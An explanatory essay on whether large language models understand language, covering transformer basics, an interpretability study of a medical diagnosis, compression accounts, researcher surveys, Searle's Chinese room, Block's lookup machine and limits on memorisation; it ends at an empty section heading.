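# Whether machines understand, and whether AI risk warnings are hype

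## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to converse and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People bring them medical questions, legal drafts and mathematical problems, and the answers are often good. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether producing these answers involves understanding. Some hold that the models understand nothing and only imitate the writing of people who do. Others hold that the models understand at least some things, though not in the way people do. Some critics also claim that those who warn of an AI catastrophe exaggerate what the technology can do, which benefits the companies and investors behind it. This claim was already common in 2023 and is still prominent in 2026.

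Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. If the doctor can ask about only one other symptom, which should it be? The model's most likely continuation was "visual disturbances", and the second most likely was "proteinuria", too much protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Queloz and Beckmann, who retell the case in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), note that a doctor would accept both answers.

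The model performed well, but it may not have understood the case. Pregnancy, headache and high blood pressure often appear near "visual disturbances" in medical writing, and a system that had learned only that association could give the same answer. For this reason, cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Millière and Buckner (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, arguing that a model can succeed by relying on a superficial regularity and can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

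Whether the model has any experience as it works through the case is another separate question, about consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, treats consciousness as its own topic and includes answers for dates as late as 2200. A person can believe that a model understands preeclampsia but experiences nothing. Someone who believes that understanding requires experience needs to argue for it.

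Finally, whether someone is exaggerating depends on what they say about a system, not on whether the system understands. A vendor who sells the model to a hospital as a replacement for its obstetricians is exaggerating, even if the model understands preeclampsia very well. Reporting the model's error rate correctly is not exaggeration, even if the model understands nothing.

### How a language model is built

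Before text reaches the network, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts need not follow the meaningful parts of a word.

The network turns each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learns in training. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention adds to a token's vector some information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport; if "baseball" came earlier in the text, the animal can drop out. Engineers call this design the transformer, and all modern language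 models rest on it. At the end of the layers the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(next token | previous tokens)

or, written out for the token in position i, P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1)). After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". To write a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the lengthened text.

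Training improves these probabilities. The network predicts each token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to reduce it. The standard measure of error is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, this "surprise" is one bit for a token given a probability of one half, and about ten bits for a token given a probability of one in a thousand. Any rules of grammar or facts about pregnancy that the network comes to contain are there because they lowered the average surprise over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, not because anyone wrote them in.

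The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the pregnant woman's symptoms, it might describe a second patient, because books of case histories do that. Post-training makes the model usable. Engineers train it on example conversations, then have people rank its answers and train it towards the higher-ranked ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers, so training can reward correct ones directly.

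Post-training also teaches many current models to write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the final answer. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves results on logic and relational reasoning tasks. This may be because a model that must answer at once has only a single pass through its layers to find the answer, whereas a model that first writes "high blood pressure in late pregnancy suggests preeclampsia" has that sentence in its input when it chooses the next symptom.

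An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The model still produces one token at a time, but it can write a request in an agreed format, such as to search a database or run code. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. A diagnostic agent could look up the patient's earlier blood tests and order a urine test.

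A language model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Predicting the end of a case history well, for example, might require only word association, or it might require something like a diagnosis. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because engineers train these models to predict the next token, the models only predict tokens and so cannot reason. The argument ignores the distinction between objective and behaviour and, less seriously, overlooks post-training, which optimises for things other than prediction. Some optimists make a similar mistake when they infer that a model which does well at such a difficult objective must have worked out how the world behaves. Neither inference can replace examining the trained network.

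### What understanding might be

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to avoid having to define thinking. He wrote that if the meaning of "Can machines think?" lay in how people commonly use the words, a Gallup poll would have to answer it, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

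Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's imitation game. The dispute has continued because the game measures performance, and sceptics who think the models imitate people expect them to do well at it. Those who still want to use the word "understand" have had to define it, and they have done so in quite different ways.

Some philosophers tie understanding to abilities. To understand why the patient is ill is to be able to explain it, draw the right conclusions, and cope when the case changes. Robert Brandom takes this view furthest, saying that a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. On this view, a model's behaviour is the evidence of whether it understands. A tester can ask the model why blurred vision would matter, then change the patient's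 age to sixty or her blood pressure to normal, and see whether the answer changes as it should. But tests cover a finite number of cases. A model can score 95% on a medical benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts, and the doctor wants to know about the patient in front of her, whose case may be unlike any in the benchmark.

Others, among them Ludwig Wittgenstein, Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm, describe understanding as seeing or grasping how things are connected. A mechanic knows not only that a driver should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, as a novice driver does, but also how the radiator, the coolant and the thermostat depend on one another, and so what to repair. On this view, the important evidence is whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. For example, its diagnosis should agree with its answers about the disease's course, complications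 and treatment, and it should correctly predict what would happen if someone lowered the patient's blood pressure without treating the cause.

A grasp of connections may consist in having an internal model, as the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943, meaning a representation inside the system whose parts are related to each other much as the parts of the thing it represents are. If Craik was right, behaviour is only indirect evidence of that grasp, and one should look inside the system. Lindsey and colleagues did this by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku activated which others on the way to its answer. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a property or thing. Important paths to "visual disturbances" ran through features for preeclampsia, which the prompt never mentions. If the model had relied on word association, the paths should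 have run straight from the symptoms to the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system, were also active. When the experimenters suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's first suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis, so the feature helped produce the original answer. The experiment is good evidence about how the model reached this answer, but it tells us little about the model's grasp of obstetrics, since it covers a single prompt and the tracing method only approximates the network.

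### Understanding as compression

Computer scientists often prefer to speak of compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and the idea suits language models because a system that can predict data does not need to store all of it. Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of today's models, uses a detective story to illustrate the step from prediction to understanding. To predict the culprit's name on the last page, a reader must have followed the facts, the lies and the motives.

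In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) try to join this tradition to the philosophers' one with an account they call competence through predictive compression. They start from the purpose of the concept, which is to help people decide whom to trust and learn from. People constantly have to make such decisions, and they cannot watch every doctor treat a thousand patients first. Asking whether a doctor understands the disease is a quicker and better guide to how she will do with the next patient than her record alone. On their account, people who ask this are looking for an internal model of the domain that is sensitive to its structure and so makes its data easier to predict and compress. The understanding is deeper as the model becomes more compact, accurate and widely applicable.

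They make compression precise with a standard measure. Let L(D) be the number of bits that it takes to write down some data D as they stand, L(M) the number that it takes to write down a model M of the data, and L(D|M) the number still needed for the data once one has the model. Then M compresses D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records, each noting ten findings as present or absent. At one bit per finding, the records take 10,000 bits. Suppose also that every patient has one of eight equally common diseases, and that the disease predicts each finding correctly 95% of the time. Naming the disease takes 3 bits per patient, and each finding then takes about 0.29 bits on average, or about 2.9 bits for all ten. The records now take roughly 5,900 bits, plus 80 for the table that links diseases to findings. Someone who knows the diseases can therefore write the same records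 in about three fifths of the space.

But a clerk who has never heard of preeclampsia can shorten the records too, by writing "RUQ" for "right upper quadrant". Queloz and Beckmann use a similar case, in which a stenographer abbreviates Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions and learns nothing about planets, whereas Johannes Kepler reduced the same tables to three laws. They therefore deny that compression is the same as understanding. Compression shows that a system has found some structure, but not what the structure belongs to. In a language model, it could belong to the habits of medical prose or to the diseases that the prose describes.

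They name five signs of understanding: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard new cases, sensible answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern. The signs work, they argue, because a person can hardly show all of them without having the internal model, and they restrict this claim to human agents "at least". The restriction matters because people must explain themselves to earn trust and to teach, which pushes human understanding towards simple principles. Training for predictive accuracy exerts no such pressure, so it should produce what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which is strong in prediction but too complicated to pass on. A model's fluent explanation of preeclampsia is therefore weaker evidence of how it reached its diagnosis than a doctor's explanation would be.

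A sceptic might complain that the account's standard for understanding is too low, since even a program that makes .zip files exploits real patterns, namely repeated strings. The authors accept that it does, and reply that such a program finds structure only in the text, not in what the text is about. That seems a fair reply, but it means the account can't give a single yes or no on whether language models understand. Each domain has to be investigated separately, and the answer in each is a matter of degree.

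All of these accounts leave out the conscious experience of seeing why something is so, which many people consider central to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann say that understanding is not a distinctive feeling. Neither a good diagnosis nor a traced internal feature will persuade those who disagree, because a system might have both and experience nothing. John Searle's argument against thinking machines rests on a related conviction, that running a program can never amount to understanding. Evidence could count for or against conscious grasp only through a theory of which physical systems are conscious, and no such theory is generally accepted. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience and someone who ties it to abilities can therefore accept every experimental result about a model and still disagree about whether it understands.

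### Anthropomorphisers, deflationists and indifferentists

Queloz and Beckmann sort the participants into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" readily apply words like "understanding" to language models. Their examples are Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, Anders Søgaard, and Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues, who in 2023 saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. "Deflationists" hold that the models are best described in statistical or mathematical terms. Queloz and Beckmann include Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, Gary Marcus, Luciano Floridi and Murray Shanahan in this camp. "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann admit that people act on this view more often than they defend it, and cite Maya Krishnan and Nicholas Carlini.

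The label "anthropomorphiser" is loaded because it suggests that the people it describes are mistaken. "Realist" is a fairer name for anyone who holds that some present systems understand some things to some degree. By that standard, Queloz and Beckmann are realists too, although they place themselves outside all three camps.

Their case against the other positions rests on the example of a doctor who must decide whether to follow a model's surprising diagnosis. Indifference to whether the model understands does not help her, because she cannot yet tell whether its output is good. A mathematical description of the network does not help either, since it applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one. If she says the model is only pattern-matching, she still has to separate pattern-matching that follows causes and symptoms from pattern-matching that follows surface features of the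 text. They argue that this distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

This argument works well against anyone who thinks that statistical vocabulary is enough for every purpose. It works less well against a deflationist who accepts the distinction but reserves the word "understanding" for something more demanding, such as conscious grasp or contact with the physical world. It also does not show that any particular model understands even in the less demanding sense. The indifferentist can partly answer it too. When an output is easy to check, as with a program that one can run, one may reasonably not care how the model arrived at it. But for the doctor, checking the answer may put her patient's life at risk.

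### What researchers believe

As Turing saw, a poll cannot settle the question, but it can show whether either side speaks for the field. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Their results cover 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. The respondents split almost evenly on language understanding, 51% to 49% according to the news site The Decoder.

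Respondents judged whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They could agree and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything, although people sometimes cite the result as a verdict on whether language models understand. Almost half of these specialists rejected even the possibility. The survey is now dated, but it shows that the division is older than the commercial boom.

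A later survey asked about present systems, but used the word "intelligent" rather than "understand". For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and neighbouring fields. Only 29% called current systems intelligent. Most respondents named generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as marks of intelligence, and between 54% and 59% said the systems lacked each of these. Only 32% said the systems lacked the ability to solve problems in a familiar domain. Many respondents therefore seem to draw their own distinction between performing and understanding. Just 23% considered embodiment relevant to intelligence, though some critics regard it as essential.

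The sample consists mostly of academics who chose to take part, and their answers describe systems that are now nearly two years old, which is a long time in this field. Researchers whose goal is to build intelligent systems, 16.2% of the sample, were more likely to call the present ones intelligent. This bears on the argument about interests, because people may come to believe what suits their work. But they may also have chosen the work because they already believed it, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

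### From understanding to interests

Three claims connect all this to the dispute over risk. The first is that present AI systems understand nothing. The second, drawn from the first, is that people who call these systems powerful, whether hopefully or fearfully, are exaggerating. The third is that warnings of catastrophe therefore work as advertising, or as a bid for favourable laws, and serve the interests of those who sell the systems. Critics call warnings that exaggerate a technology's power in this way "criti-hype".

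Neither "therefore" holds without a further premise. Inferring that machines' power is exaggerated because they lack understanding requires the premise that a system without understanding cannot do what people claim it can. Whether that premise is plausible depends on what understanding is. If it is a robust ability, the premise is nearly true by definition, but the critic has to show that understanding is missing by finding failures, and must give up that claim in any domain where the failures stop. If understanding is conscious grasp, the critic can deny it to every present machine without testing any of them, but such a machine might still diagnose illness better than any doctor or break into computers better than any human. Proving that a machine lacks conscious grasp therefore doesn't show that its abilities are exaggerated.

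Showing that the warnings are self-interested, and not just exaggerated, takes a different kind of evidence: that the people who issue them also gain from them. Even that would not show whether the warnings are true. In 2022, Michael and colleagues also asked their respondents whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. A substantial minority agreed with the statement, which did not mention understanding.

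## Arguments that no program could understand

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. If he was right, nobody needs to test a language model to know that its program alone gives it no understanding. His argument, known as the Chinese room, is probably the most widely discussed in cognitive science since Turing's test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, which also reports that there is still no consensus on whether it is sound.

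Searle was responding to Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers say no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could also answer no, because his team had given it a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to "weak AI", the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind. He objected to "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

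### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. Then they pass him a third batch, with more rules for which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story, the third the questions, the symbols he returns the answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

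The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To an outsider, his answers in both languages look equally good. But he knows what the English stories are about, while he answers the Chinese questions only by comparing shapes. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

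The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Searle's argument as a short refutation of strong AI. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. But Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave the argument a more general form, with three premises:

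1. Programs are syntactic: they specify what to do with symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have semantic content: a thought about a hamburger is about hamburgers.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.

It follows that a program alone is not a mind and is not enough to produce one. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and Searle claims that no amount of symbol manipulation creates it. He uses the room to support the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics, since the man in it has all the rules for manipulating the symbols and still doesn't know what any of them mean.

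The conclusion is narrower than many people who cite it suppose. Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He left open whether people might one day build a thinking machine from silicon. In his view, such a machine would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's power to produce a mind, much as an electric engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He argued that running a program would not be enough to give a machine those powers.

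### Who understands Chinese?

Many of Searle's critics agree that the man understands no Chinese. In what is called the systems reply, they argue that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, his notes and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands. Against the short version of Searle's argument, they deny that the man's ignorance shows that the program can run without producing understanding. Against the longer version, they deny that syntax is insufficient for semantics, and hold that the room gives no reason to think it is insufficient.

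Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the system, because the system is just a part of him.

That last step is open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objects that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though the person couldn't, so a part can do something the whole person can't. David Cole imagines someone asking Searle, in Chinese, how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. The answers Searle works out from the rules do not describe his own height or breakfast. If running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, it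 is someone other than Searle, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence about what they understand.

Searle had considered the suggestion that a second subsystem in the man might understand Chinese. He says the only reason to believe in it is that the man gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. The comparison is weak, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story. But Searle is right that his critics have not shown that the memorised program understands. However, he set out to prove that it doesn't, and the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that.

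### Robots, simulated brains and other minds

People learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating hamburgers. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand the word too if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its supporters can accept all three of Searle's premises, including that syntax alone is not enough. But they reject the stronger conclusion, which people often draw from the Chinese room, that a computer could never understand. They think a program together with the right causal connections to the world might be enough.

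Searle replies by supposing that some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms, though he knows nothing about either. He has more symbols to handle but understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, objected that this shows only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that another kind might still work. The objection seems right, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones. For a model trained on text, the difficulty of connecting words to the world is known as the grounding problem.

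Another reply imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story, and argues that if she understands the story, the program must too. People who make this reply may concede that Schank's program understood nothing, but they hold that syntax can sometimes be enough. Searle responds by having the man open and close valves in a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The correct Chinese answers come out at the end, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He says a simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a computer simulation of digestion does not digest a pizza.

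In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn described a case to bring out a consequence of Searle's view. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons with chips one at a time, and each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. On Searle's view, she would go on speaking exactly as before, but at some point she would stop meaning anything by it. This raises the questions of when that would happen and whether she could notice. Searle can accept that it would happen, but then he must also accept that whether she understands makes no difference to anything she says or does.

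The other-minds reply objects to holding people and computers to different standards, rather than to any of the three premises. We judge from other people's behaviour that they understand Chinese, so we should conclude that a computer that behaves the same way understands it too. Searle answers that the question is what he attributes to others when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. That distinction is fair, but he still has to explain why understanding evolved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, natural selection acts on behaviour, so it would not favour a creature that understands over one that could behave just as well without understanding. Perhaps Searle's best answer is that brains happen to produce the behaviour through understanding, even if something else could have produced it.

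### A very slow room and a very dark one

Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story built to draw a particular reaction from its audience. He objects that readers picture a man with a rule book and some slips of paper. A program that could discuss anything in Chinese would need memory, knowledge of the world and ways of drawing inferences, and the story discourages readers from thinking about these. Once readers consider them, Dennett says, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands.

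The picture leaves out the scale of the computation. A fairly small modern language model might have ten billion weights, and in the usual design it uses each of them in at least one multiplication for every token. A man who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years to produce a single token and several thousand years to give a short answer about the hamburger.

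Dennett also thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems to be right. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. So neither size nor speed shows that a program understands. But the program's size does give us a reason to distrust our first reaction to the story, and Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for understanding rests mostly on that reaction.

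Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, attack the same claim with a parallel case. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the Churchlands' example, a critic tests this by waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that forces alone are not enough for light. He is wrong because his hand moves about 10^15 times too slowly to make visible waves. The Churchlands argue that what a room seems to contain is poor evidence when nobody yet understands the phenomenon, and that Searle's premise about syntax assumes most of what he wants to prove.

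The Churchlands don't think the room understands Chinese. They think programs like Schank's have the wrong architecture and that machines built more like brains may do better. They object to the claim that Searle has proved anything about every possible program.

Searle thinks syntax is relevantly different from electromagnetism. Electromagnetic waves are physical and have causal powers that physicists can investigate. Zeros and ones, considered as symbols, have no physical properties, since anything from silicon to beer cans can stand for them, so they have no hidden powers to discover. But a computer running a program is a physical thing. David Chalmers makes this point by parodying Searle's argument: a recipe is only marks on paper, marks on paper are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. Searle's conclusion is true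 if "program" means the text of the instructions, but hardly anyone would deny that. If it means a machine at work, the machine is more than syntax, and the argument does not work as it stands.

Searle could reply that silicon, water pipes and a man following rules can all run the same program, and that they have nothing in common except a pattern of causes and effects. The disagreement is then about whether that pattern is enough for understanding. It is enough for some things, since a plastic heart really pumps blood, but not for others, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Searle believes that understanding is like the storm and his opponents believe it is like the heart, and the Chinese room argument doesn't settle which of them is right.

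### Networks whose rules nobody wrote

Schank's team wrote their scripts by hand, while a language model's weights come from training. Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more units in the network. One man could also carry out the same computation alone, step by step, given enough time.

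None of the three premises depends on who wrote the rules, so if the argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a trained network. But Copeland found a flaw in the step from the man to the network. Searle himself warns against assuming that a simulation shares the properties of what it simulates. By the same reasoning, a network may understand Chinese even if a man simulating it does not.

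Training also weakens Searle's supporting claim that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. That was plausible for a restaurant script, because the programmers had decided what each symbol stood for. No engineer decided what the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku would stand for. Lindsey and colleagues had to find out, and when they suppressed the feature for preeclampsia, the model's answer changed. The feature affected the answer before anyone had named it, which counts against the reply that the researchers supplied its meaning by naming it. This shows that programmers and users are not the source of everything that looks like meaning in such a system, though it doesn't prove that the feature means anything to the model in Searle's sense.

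### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding, but by 2010 he was saying that its conclusion also concerned consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this. Searle had come to hold that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious, which explains why he gives so much weight to what the man in the room would report. If understanding must be available to consciousness, a man who finds no understanding in himself doesn't understand. Without that link, as Larry Hauser has argued, the man might be wrong even if it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing.

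The link between understanding and consciousness has some plausibility. Hearing a sentence in one's own language feels very different from hearing noise of the same length, and understanding seems to account for much of the difference. A machine that experienced nothing might produce sentences that meant something to its readers but nothing to it. Terry Horgan takes this to be the real lesson of the Chinese room. He holds that a state cannot be about anything in its own right unless it has a felt character. The usual objection, that a doctor still understands preeclampsia while she is asleep, does not refute Searle, because he requires only that the understanding could become conscious.

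One argument against linking understanding to experience is that people credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without having any theory of what they experience. Teachers also correct a pupil's language by what the pupil says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" but has the experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" He still answers "12", as he should. If experience determines what he understood, he misunderstood the question. But a teacher who found that he always answered correctly, and could explain why, would have no reason to correct him.

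The teacher's standard seems better for the purposes Queloz and Beckmann describe, such as deciding whose diagnosis to trust, and the Chinese room argument doesn't show that it is wrong. Someone who instead wants to know whether a sentence means anything to whoever produces it may reasonably require consciousness as well.

In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, but when the questioner brought up Searle, it answered that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Post-training shapes how a model answers questions about itself, so neither answer is much evidence of whether it understands.

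Searle establishes that good answers do not logically guarantee understanding, if understanding includes a conscious grasp of meaning. But he grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task.

### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block reached a related conclusion in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) without relying on consciousness. He noted that there are only finitely many sensible conversations of a limited length, and imagined programmers writing them all down and storing them in a machine. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass Turing's test on any topic without working anything out, and any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

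Philosophers later named this machine Blockhead. If it isn't intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and no conversation of fixed length can show by itself whether a system is intelligent. Block claimed that some kinds of inner working are not intelligent, and a machine that only retrieves stored replies is a convincing example. He did not claim that only one kind is intelligent.

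Could anyone build it? Suppose that a machine uses 50,000 different tokens. The number of strings of 100 tokens, each about the length of a paragraph, is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A table of every possible 100-token string would need 10^390 universes, even at one atom per entry. Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's machine needs to store only the sensible ones. But even if only eight tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 8^100, or about 10^90, sensible strings, which is ten billion times the number of atoms. And real conversations often run to thousands of tokens.

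In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) applies similar reasoning to Searle's rule book. Someone outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions and the book has finitely many pages, so it cannot list every answer and must contain a method of multiplication. A real interrogator can ask only finitely many questions, so the appeal to infinity is not quite enough by itself, but the sizes above support the same conclusion for finite conversations.

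Choi turns this into a measure of "intelligence density",

I = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and C is the length of its full description. As a table of products grows, C grows with every entry and I falls towards zero. A fixed method for multiplying numbers of any length has a constant C while N increases without limit, so I increases too. In Choi's terms, the table memorises and the method knows.

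Choi also claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics, for any domain where correct answers can be specified. The claim depends on defining meaning as the choice and ordering of operations that yields correct answers. Searle would reject this definition, because the man in the room meets it without knowing Chinese. The argument about the rule book, which shows that the room contains far more than a list of replies, is more useful and does not depend on the definition.

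### How much a language model can store

Critics sometimes suggest that a language model is a kind of Blockhead that retrieves pieces of its training text. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can store. They trained hundreds of small transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights), on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored something about that string. As the number of strings grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

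At that rate, a model with ten billion parameters can store 36 billion bits, or 4.5 gigabytes. Suppose it trains on ten trillion tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so the whole corpus takes 156 trillion bits, more than 4,000 times the model's capacity. Text is predictable, so good compression might reduce it to three bits per token, but the corpus would still be more than 800 times the model's capacity.

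The margin is smaller for the largest models. If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds far beyond the sizes Morris and colleagues tested, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits, about an eighth of the same compressed corpus. Even a model that stored the whole corpus would fall far short of Block's machine, which needs 10^90 entries to have a reply to every sensible conversation, including those nobody has ever had. A language model that answers new questions well must therefore be computing its answers somehow.

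A model may still have memorised particular passages. The limit applies to the total amount it can memorise, and it can use part of that capacity for a famous speech or an exam question that appears on hundreds of websites. If it has memorised the question, a correct answer is weak evidence that it did more than recall it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. With still more text, this memorisation declined and the models began to generalise.

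Block's argument therefore holds as a point of logic, since behaviour alone never proves how a system works. In practice, limits on storage rule out the lookup table, but they don't show what a model uses instead. A rule about which words tend to follow "headache" in case reports and a rule about how preeclampsia causes headaches both take up very little space.

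## Whether meaning can be learned from text

Some linguists and philosophers argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what a word means, however well it predicts where the word will occur. The text may contain the word "headache" millions of times, but it gives the model only the word and not the sensation. Searle claims that no program could understand. These critics object only to text as the thing to learn from, so their argument might not apply to a program that learned from something else.

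### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. If she already speaks another language, the task is very difficult but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be her first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, because each definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. Grounding is the missing connection between a symbol and a thing in the world.

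A dictionary can teach new words to anyone who already knows some of the words in it. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader has to know beforehand, treating the dictionary as a network of words that define one another. A reader can learn any word whose definition uses only words she knows, then use it to learn others. She can learn the whole dictionary only if she starts with at least one word from every loop of definitions. If the dictionary defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", a reader who knows neither can't learn them from it. A person who starts with such a vocabulary, even a small one, can learn the rest from text, but a model trained on text alone seems to start without any words it understands.

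Harnad proposed grounding basic words in the senses. In his account, people form internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Other words can then be defined using such names. He was criticising programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might be good at learning the features. However, a network trained only on text has no sensory input from which to learn them.

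### The octopus on the cable

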